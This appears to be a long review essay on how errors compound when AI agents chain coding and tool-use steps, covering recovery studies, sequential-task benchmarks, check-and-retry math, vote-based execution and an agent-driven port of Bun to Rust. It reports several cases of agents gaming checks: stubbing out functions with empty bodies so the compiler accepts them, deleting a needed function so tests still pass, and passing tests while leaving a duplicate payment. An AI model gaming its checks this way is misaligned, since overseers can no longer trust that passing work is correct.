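An agent that notices an error can also change its approach and do better on later steps. METR's early transcripts show this ability improving from GPT-4 to o1. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, o1 was much less likely to keep repeating an action that had already failed, such as running a command that produced the same error each time.

They also describe two attempts to debug a small Python program. GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and gave up after many attempts to fix it. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, then botched several attempts to move it. It finally rewrote the whole file, which worked.

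These results are historical, since the models date from 2023 and 2024. The comparison covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often either model recovered and went on to succeed. o1's failures were also on harder tasks. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, so agents have more room to recover than they would in a live system.

In a newer and much larger study, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and human annotators checked the transcripts and made the final decisions. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the model had recovered from at least one error. If every error had made the run fail, the success rate would have been about 10% instead of 34%.

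So treating every error as final badly underestimates these agents. But the 71% figure covers only runs that ended well, so it isn't the share of all errors that agents recover from. In the 1,184 failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the agent had a median of one step to recover before the annotators judged the run lost. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared about ten steps after the error. These judgements rely on hindsight, since "lost" means that the agent never recovered, and it might have done so on another attempt.

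Agents saw error signals about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). They responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in 37% of failed runs before the run was lost. Part of this difference is probably because failed runs had fewer steps in which a response could count. Still, agents often carried on after a warning, and many that did react fixed the wrong thing. After a run was lost, the agent mainly tried to fix a misdiagnosed problem in 24% of cases and kept repeating the same approach in 15%. The 15% figure is not comparable with METR's counts of repeated actions, which cover repetition as a cause of failure, not what the agent did afterwards. It does show that agents were still repeating themselves in 2025.

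Recovery is much rarer when an error produces no warning. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made while using tools for jobs such as telephone support, banking and managing personal apps. They restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models continue from there. Many of these errors look like successes to the agent. For instance, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change went through.

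The best model made a complete recovery in only 16% of cases without help, and in 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. A complete recovery meant fixing the error without damaging anything else, finishing the task, and, if there was a user, telling them about the error. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and could not establish whether another 57 were fixable, so no agent could have scored 100%. Most of the models also continued from a history that a different model had written. The 16% rate is still low, but none of the tasks involved coding, where failing commands and tests expose more errors.

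Agents could pass a task's test without fixing the earlier error. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the original test left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In a chain, a step that left a duplicate payment would count as a success, and the next step would start from the wrong balance.

Agents that operate programs through the screen seem to have similar trouble. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that they lack both the tendency and the ability to recover from errors on their own, but that explicit recovery procedures helped considerably when the model was good enough at reading the screen and tracking what had changed.

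## Agents tested on sequences of coding tasks

Much of the evidence on how errors spread comes from artificial tasks or from single runs that people examined afterwards. In 2026, several groups tested agents on longer tasks and on sequences of changes to one program, which are closer to what users would ask of them.

### Longer tasks, built separately

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they thought a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (over two hours). Each subject has 33 tasks at each length. The models made 23,392 attempts using two scaffolds. The results below come from the simpler scaffold, which doesn't give the model a notepad.

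The longer tasks are separate problems rather than chains of the shorter ones. One short software task is to fix an off-by-one error in a single function. A medium task is to repair a web application that queries its database separately for every order, and a long one is to add login tokens to four parts of a web service. The very long tasks include moving a codebase from Python 2 to Python 3. An agent that fails to add the login tokens may still fix off-by-one errors reliably.

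Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit by dividing every task, whatever its length, into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. In the database task, an agent gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The table shows the average scores of the ten models.

| Subject | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
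|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Two-thirds of the fall in the software score happens between short and medium tasks, and the score barely changes between medium and long ones. If failures built up steadily with length, it should have fallen there too. The choice of tasks may matter as much as their length. In a trial with only 19 tasks, the average software score was 0.25 on long tasks and 0.68 on very long ones.

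Agents barely get worse at document processing as tasks get longer, probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command), while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

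The averages also combine very different results from strong and weak models. On long and very long software tasks together, five models fully succeeded in 70% to 82% of attempts, and the other five did so in 21% or fewer. The study includes no Claude or GPT models.

Model rankings changed with task length, although some of the changes are probably noise. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks across all subjects (94.9%) and came fourth on very long ones (66.7%), but the top four models were within two percentage points on short tasks. The change is more convincing for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from about 75% on short tasks to 55% on very long ones, and Qwen3 30B, which fell from about 76% to 34%. A buyer who compared only their short-task results would have missed the difference on very long tasks.

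The test's own limits may have caused some failures on long tasks. The program stopped an attempt after 120,000 tokens of input, allowed 2,048 tokens of output per step, and ended any run that repeated the same action three times within six steps. Such limits are more likely to affect long tasks, as the step limit in *Odysseys* did.

### A baseline of independent steps

Khanal and colleagues also compared their results with a version of the multiplication rule. They treated a medium task as two short tasks and a long task as four, so the predicted success rates are the short-task rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. They concluded that success falls faster than predicted for most models, but worked through only two cases, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones. The table applies their rule to all ten models, using rates of full success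 across the three subjects.

| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Long, predicted | Long, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
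| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Six models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, although GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only 0.2 percentage points. On long tasks, only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted, and the other eight did better. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that success rates generally fall faster than they would if steps were independent.

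Most of these differences are also within the margin of error. If we carry the paper's 95% confidence intervals through the calculation, the predicted and actual ranges overlap in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Mistral Nemo, which did worse than predicted on medium tasks, and Mistral Small 3.2, which did better than predicted on long ones.

The predictions depend heavily on how many short tasks a long one counts as. Counting it as four roughly matches the difference in tool calls in the paper's software examples, but four is much too low if tasks are measured by how long they take a human. If an hour-long task counted as twelve five-minute tasks, the predicted success rate for Kimi K2.5 would be 47%, far below the 79% it achieved on long tasks.

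Khanal and colleagues cite runs that ended before the agent completed even one subtask as further evidence that errors lead to more errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But these runs contain no completed subtask that could have left a hidden mistake for later ones. A simpler explanation is that the very long tasks are harder from the start. Overall, the study shows that longer software tasks are harder for these models, but it provides little evidence about what happens when an agent chains tasks it can already do.

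The paper does, however, recommend a form of chaining, in which users split long tasks into short ones and restart the agent for each. It estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on very long tasks to its short-task rate of 92.9%, but 92.9% is the chance of completing one piece. If a task has four pieces that must all succeed, and their outcomes are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is 74.5%, which is lower than the rate without splitting. Splitting would help only if the pieces were easier than ordinary short tasks, or if someone caught and repeated the failed ones.

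### The same steps alone and in sequence

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a direct test by giving agents the same pieces of work both alone and in sequence. The benchmark, originally called EvoClaw, uses the histories of seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the search tool ripgrep. The researchers grouped the changes between two releases of each project into milestones, such as moving to a new version of a database library. The benchmark has 98 scored milestones, 9 to 23 per project.

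When an agent attempts a single milestone in isolation, it starts from the project's real code, including the developers' earlier changes. When it attempts the milestones in sequence, it starts from the old release and builds each milestone on its own earlier work. A milestone counts as done once the agent submits it, and nobody corrects the code before the next one. The agent works through the sequence in one session, and its scaffold summarises the history when the context gets too long.

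In other benchmarks of successive changes, the agent doesn't inherit its own earlier code. In the software part of *EvoArena* (2026), the agent also works through a series of milestones in order in one project, but the benchmark applies the correct update after each one. A mistake in one milestone therefore can't leave broken code for the next, though the benchmark still tests whether an agent can cope with a changing codebase.

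Deng and colleagues scored each milestone with the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent's code passes. Precision compares the number of tests the agent fixed with the number it broke, so it falls when a change damages working features.

Frontier models scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but when the milestones had to be completed in sequence, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source scaffold OpenHands. The same model scored 36% in Anthropic's scaffold, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 29% in OpenAI's. The drop varied a lot between projects. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

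No agent passed every test on more than 13.4% of milestones in sequence. This doesn't by itself show that the steps interfered with one another. If every failed milestone leaves behind a failing test that the agent never repairs, no later milestone can fully pass. An agent that fully completes 65% of milestones in isolation would then get a perfect result on about 13% of the milestones in a 14-step sequence, the average length here, by the multiplication rule alone. The score of over 80% on isolated milestones includes partial credit, so a 65% rate of complete success is quite possible.

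The fall in the average score is better evidence, though it also counts some errors more than once. Each milestone comes with about 6,200 older tests that the program should still pass. A defect from milestone 3 can therefore lower the scores of milestones 4 to 12 even if it makes none of them harder to build.

Recall avoids most of this double counting, because it covers only the new tests. For Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold, average recall in sequence was 56%, and precision was 38%. On isolated milestones, assuming the model scored over 80% like the others, both must have been at least two-thirds, because their harmonic mean can't reach 80% if either is lower. Recall therefore fell by at least 10 percentage points in sequence, so new features became harder to add, and precision fell further. Agents kept adding features throughout the sequence, but damage to older features accumulated.

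This is good evidence that chaining tasks can itself cause failures, since the requested changes were the same in both conditions. But it doesn't establish how much of the failure comes from the agent's faulty code and how much from its long session, in which self-conditioning could also play a part. The session also let agents get to know the code, so in the first half of a sequence they typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones alone. They needed more later, when they had more errors to fix.

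The steps were also long. An average milestone changes 570 lines of code across 27 files, and Deng and colleagues estimate that most would take a person one to three days. An agent that fails one isolated step in a thousand leaves far fewer defects for later steps than one that gets a fifth of each milestone wrong. The size of the drop is therefore not a reliable estimate for chains of one-minute edits.

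The way Deng and colleagues wrote the instructions may have slightly inflated the isolated scores. Reviewers ran a strong agent on each milestone alone, looked at the tests it failed and added missing details until leading models scored 80% to 90%. They also ran whole sequences to find gaps, but the 80% to 90% target was for isolated milestones. The effect seems small compared with a drop of more than 40 points, since the first round of revisions changed milestone scores by about 5 points and the second by no more than 2.

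### How one defect reaches later steps

Deng and colleagues followed every test that went from passing to failing in Opus 4.6's runs until the agent fixed it or the sequence ended. Failures inherited from earlier milestones became more common as the sequences went on. In one project, Apache Dubbo, a chain of components decides which of them should handle each parameter of a request. The task was to skip a conversion step for one kind of parameter. The developers' version still lets the last component accept the parameter, then skips the conversion. The agent instead made that component reject the parameter, and three older tests began to fail.

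Tests don't catch every defect of this kind. In the command-line shell Nushell, the agent had to make the compiler report an error when a "break" command appears outside a loop. Instead, it suppressed the error everywhere and deleted the function that lets the compiler check whether it is inside a loop. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". The benchmark counted the step as a success, but anyone who needed the deleted function later would have to write it again.

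Ordinary bugs seem to cause most of the damage. Deng and colleagues attribute about 57% of the events in these chains of errors to code that had the right purpose but was implemented incorrectly, and the rest to missing pieces and unnecessary changes. A language model made these judgements by comparing the agent's code with the developers', so the percentage is approximate.

### Programs that agents build from nothing

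*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents start from an empty folder and make every design decision themselves, whereas agents working on an established project start with a structure that experienced developers chose. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that ties the search closely to Python at the start may have to rewrite much of it later.

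Each checkpoint starts a new session that keeps the agent's code but not its conversation, so errors in an old conversation can't affect the model. It can still see its earlier mistakes in the code.

Orlanski and colleagues count a checkpoint as strictly correct if the program passes all of its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of checkpoints strictly correct, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 8.2%. Excluding the tests from earlier checkpoints raised the rates to 28.1% and 20.9%. The paper calls this measure "correct in isolation", but the agent was still working on its own earlier code. The benchmark does not measure how agents do on a checkpoint when they start from correct code.

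GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements at 55 of the 196 checkpoints, and its work was strictly correct at 29 of them. At the other 26, the new part worked but something older did not. The 29 strictly correct checkpoints came from 18 problems, and no model solved any problem from beginning to end.

The share of checkpoints that passed their most basic tests, averaged over models, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Part of this fall could come from inheriting poor code, but later requests may also be harder. For example, searching by code structure is harder than searching for plain text, regardless of who wrote the existing code. If an agent crashed partway through a problem, its remaining checkpoints also counted as failures. Without a comparison in which agents extend correct code, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from agents building on their own earlier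 work.

The scores are low partly because Orlanski and colleagues dropped problems that frontier agents could complete in one go, as well as problems that didn't seriously test design decisions. The hidden tests also cover cases that the instructions leave the agent to work out. GPT-5.5 passed the basic tests in about two-thirds of checkpoints, so its programs usually performed their main function.

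### Messier code and later failures

SlopCodeBench is mainly meant to measure how code quality changes. Orlanski and colleagues track erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

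Code written by people also gets messier, but more slowly. Average erosion was 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects. The comparison is rough because the open-source projects were established codebases, while the agents' programs were new and small.

The evidence that messier code caused later failures is weak. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, which is practically zero. The number of lines in the program predicted the pass rate somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.212. The correlation between program size and cost was stronger, at 0.502, so agents tended to spend more on later checkpoints when the program was larger.

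When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bloated code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of strictly correct checkpoints also fell, from 29 to 18. This result also suggests that messy code was not the main cause of failure, because the cleaner programs did worse. However, the instruction may have had other effects, such as making the model follow the requirements less closely, and three to eight checkpoints may be too few for poor structure to matter much. So far, there is much better evidence that broken features carry over from step to step than that messy code causes failures.

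The results reported here for this benchmark and the one by Deng and colleagues don't cover models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models tended to do better on both benchmarks, though not always. On SlopCodeBench, Opus 4.7 was strictly correct slightly less often than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by only four percentage points.

### Human help on real tasks

In ordinary use, a person can step in before an error spreads. OpenAI found in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks its researchers had given to agents in the previous six months. People had to steer the agents more on harder tasks.

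OpenAI's figure doesn't show that chaining failed, because it combines different kinds of cases. A researcher might have corrected a bug that would have ruined the later steps, supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, or changed their mind about what they wanted. Only the first would be evidence that errors build up. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

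The figure limits what we can conclude from the successes. If a researcher redirects an agent after three hours and it finishes the job, the result doesn't show that the agent could have done the work alone. But some of the successful tasks involved no intervention, so the agents could sometimes complete half a day's work without help.

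## Checking and repeating steps

An automatic check, like a human supervisor, can reject a bad step and have the agent redo it before later steps build on the mistake. With good enough checks, an agent can finish chains of steps that the multiplication rule predicts it would almost never finish.

### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability *p*, and a check catches a fraction *d* of its failures and never rejects correct work. Suppose also that after each rejection the agent returns to the state before the step and tries again until the check accepts its work, and that the attempts are independent.

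An attempt is right with probability *p*, and the check then accepts it. It is wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Otherwise the check rejects it, and it leaves nothing behind. The chance that the accepted result is right is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)d}$$

If *p* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.9, this comes to 0.95/0.955, or about 99.5%. The chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 0.6% without the check to about 59% with it. The extra work is small, since the agent needs about 105 attempts on average to get through the 100 steps.

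The failure rate that remains after checking is roughly (1 − p)(1 − d), which is 0.5% here. Improving the check therefore helps about as much as improving the agent. The chain's success rate would rise to about 95% if the check caught 99% of failures instead of 90%, or if the agent's own failure rate fell from 5% to 0.5%.

The timing of the check also matters. If a check that catches 90% of faulty results ran only at the end of the 100 steps, the agent would need nine or ten attempts at the whole chain on average to pass it, and only about 6% of the accepted results would be right. Early checks also stop errors from spreading. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a step is about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was, though part of that may be because errors cluster in difficult runs.

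### Weaker checks and repeated failures

Real checks reject some correct work, and real agents have limited time. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that covers both. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and the check accepts it, and *s* the chance that the check accepts an attempt at all, right or wrong. With at most *N* attempts, the chance of ending up with a right result is

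$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted results that are correct, and the term in brackets is the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt. With no false rejections and unlimited attempts, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

The table applies these formulas to the same 100 steps. In every row the agent gets 95% of steps right on the first attempt, and every check catches 90% of failures.

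| Conditions | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| No check | 0.6% |
| Check, unlimited attempts | 59% |
| Check, at most two attempts per step | 48% |
| Check that also rejects 10% of correct work, unlimited attempts | 56% |
| Check that also rejects 10% of correct work, at most two attempts | 8% |
| Check, unlimited attempts, a tenth of failures recur every time | 38% |
| Check, unlimited attempts, half of failures recur every time | 6% |

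False rejections mostly waste time when an agent has unlimited attempts, but with few attempts they can do more harm than the check does good. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged an agent's patches. When the agent had only one attempt, using the judge at a fixed threshold lowered the share of issues the agent resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent could not submit another.

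Recurring failures are a bigger problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Even a perfect check couldn't raise that figure. Switching to a different model may not help much either, since Llama's success rates on individual problems have a 0.80 correlation with Gemma-7B's.

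Unlimited attempts are dangerous on steps the agent always gets wrong, because a check that misses 10% of failures will eventually accept a wrong result, after about ten attempts on average. A workflow designer could instead stop the agent after three rejections and ask for help. In the example with independent failures, three attempts give almost all of the benefit, and the check would reject all three attempts on about 73% of the steps the agent can never do.

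*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with older models. With a penalty for accepting faulty code, the best maximum number of attempts was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves carried none. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that finally passes the tests is more likely to be faulty.

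Separate checks can also make the same mistake. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one made almost no difference to final success on those problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised final success by 1 to 5 percentage points.

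The formulas also assume that going back to the state before the step removes the cause of the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents, mostly on research questions. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In 31% of the runs, a deviation was flagged but no response removed it. This last result is partly due to the study including only failed runs, and a language model annotated them.

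### A million moves without an error

An agent can sometimes replace a separate check by answering the same question several times and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

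Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, for each move. Each call received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position that would result. The context therefore never grew or accumulated a history of the model's errors.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to lead by *k* votes is

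$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Ordinary answers were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, half of all attempts without voting would fail within about 700 moves. With a three-vote lead, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion, so the system should solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. In the actual run, it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Going from a thousand steps to a million would multiply the cost by about 2,000, compared with 1,000 if the cost per step stayed the same. Giving each call more moves raises the cost much faster, because the call is less likely to get the whole sequence right. By the paper's formulas, at 99% accuracy per move, calls of 1,000 moves are over 10,000 times as expensive as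 single moves.

So a model with a noticeable error rate can complete a very long chain. But Meyerson and colleagues removed most of what makes long work difficult. Every prompt contained the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model didn't have to plan, decide what counted as a step or remember anything from earlier. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they were testing execution, not planning.

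Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, more voting makes the result worse: the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning if the winner needs a three-vote lead, and a 2% chance if it needs a ten-vote lead. There were signs of this in the Hanoi run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

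*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that this is a serious obstacle in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where two groups of pieces have to swap places along a line. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt supplied the strategy and the model made one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on larger puzzles it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. In this setup, it couldn't reliably solve the puzzle beyond 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), and voting couldn't fix the moves it consistently got wrong.

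The model could solve longer puzzles, up to 13 pieces a side or 195 moves, when it worked out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed. Looking ahead sometimes exposed a mistake that the model couldn't see when it considered one move alone. Cutting work into the smallest possible steps can therefore remove information that would help the agent correct itself.

The difference between a million moves in one puzzle and fewer than 200 in the other is striking because both consist of simple moves with a known strategy. The average success rate on single moves would not have predicted this difference, which depends on whether there are any moves the model usually gets wrong.

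Voting is also harder to apply to software because two correct programs rarely match line for line, whereas Hanoi moves can be compared exactly. Someone has to decide which differences between programs matter, and running tests is usually the simplest way to do that.

### Tests as checks on software

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that such tests are less comprehensive than a proof checker and can make errors in both directions. They miss faults that their inputs don't trigger, and they reject correct programs that behave differently from what the test writers expected.

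METR (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards. In the study, published in March, four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

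Maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the merge rates for AI patches by this figure, so 100% means that AI patches were accepted as often as the human ones. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. According to METR, roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

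METR's averages give a rough estimate of *d*. The gaps before and after the adjustment (35 and 24 points) imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and about 33% were good enough to merge by the adjusted standard. The tests therefore stopped about 42 of the 67 patches in every 100 that were not good enough, which makes *d* about 0.64 when calculated from unrounded figures. In the 100-step example, a check of that quality would raise the success rate to about 15%, well short of 59%.

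That estimate is probably too pessimistic for chains. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and the next step can often build on such code. They rejected others because the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which is much more likely to make a chain fail. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviews, as a human contributor would, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

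The study covers models only up to late 2025, and the issues were small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. Tests may miss more problems in larger changes because more can go wrong, but better tests than those in these three projects could catch more.

False rejections seemed rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But OpenAI warns that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict, because their writers wanted to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. Since agents in a workflow have a limited number of attempts, such tests could stop the workflow even when every step is correct.

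How well a check works also depends on which agent it is checking. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar compared the ordinary tests with a much more thorough set. The ordinary tests let through 1.5% of wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of wrong solutions by GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. Even so, Stroebl and colleagues found that solutions that passed were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model, because weaker models produce many more wrong solutions.

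A better agent can therefore make a check's *d* worse while the final results improve. A team also can't measure *d* once and assume it will stay the same with a new model. People wrote all of these tests, and tests that an agent writes for its own code could easily contain the same misunderstandings as the code.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The best-documented case of a very large job with strong checks is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and includes several tools for JavaScript developers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how one engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows that translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The workflows used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.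 The model use would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, so they didn't see the writer's reasoning. At peak, 64 copies worked at once.

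None of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for the agents, each with a clear test of success. The agents next fixed crashes in Bun's main commands, and then failures in its test suite. The suite makes more than a million comparisons. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. The number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23 two days after the suite's first full run on the project's servers. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms.

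The checks needed a person to oversee them. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they started replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepted because they contained no errors. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Earlier, agents sharing a copy of the code had disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Both failures would have recurred, despite any number of retries, if a person had not noticed them and changed the process.

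Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but no longer did). In one, which neither the reviewers nor the tests caught, an agent had set a size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment describing the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

If we count each file as a step and assume that each regression came from a different file, about 1.3% of the steps were still wrong after all the checks. If every step had to succeed, the chain failed, but the errors were few enough for the team to fix afterwards, and the result was good enough to use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version of Bun. Willison also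 noted that, as of 19 July, this version had not yet appeared in a regular numbered release.

This is good evidence that agents can complete a huge number of small coding jobs in one project when checks are strong and someone improves the process along the way. It is weaker evidence about long chains of steps, because translating 1,448 files is close to a batch of separate jobs, although the later repairs depended on one another much more. The old program also showed what the new one should do, and its file structure gave a ready-made way to divide the work. Few projects start with a complete working example and a million comparisons to test the new program against it.

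Sumner also has an interest in the result, since he discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works there. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, so the port doesn't show what the agents would have done alone. One success also can't establish a success rate, especially since a team whose port failed would be less likely to write about it. Nobody has repeated the port without the reviewers or with a less thorough test suite, so we don't know how much of the success came from the checks and how much from the model making few mistakes.

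## How to test chaining directly

Researchers could test whether an agent can chain short tasks by running the same steps alone and in sequence, with the same agent and scoring, then comparing the sequence's success rate with the product of the isolated rates. Nobody appears to have run the full design proposed below, although several studies cover parts of it. The closest published proposal comes from Peng and colleagues, who want benchmarks to predict success on a long task from results on its short stages, and only then measure it. Their "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, which is zero when the prediction is right and positive when the agent does worse than predicted.

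### Steps and chain lengths

Suppose a programmer wants a small online shop to accept discount codes. The programmer divides the job into steps that would each take a skilled person about three minutes, such as adding a discount field to the order record, applying the discount to the total and printing it on the receipt. Twenty such steps would take about an hour.

Each step needs its own hidden tests, and its instructions must specify every name and format that later steps rely on. Otherwise an agent could call a field "discount" where the reference solution has "discount_rate", and fail later tests even though its code works. The instructions must also request everything the later tests require. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain where the developers' fix for one bug changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned, and a later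 test failed because it depended on the missing changes. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether the agent can follow a list of steps.

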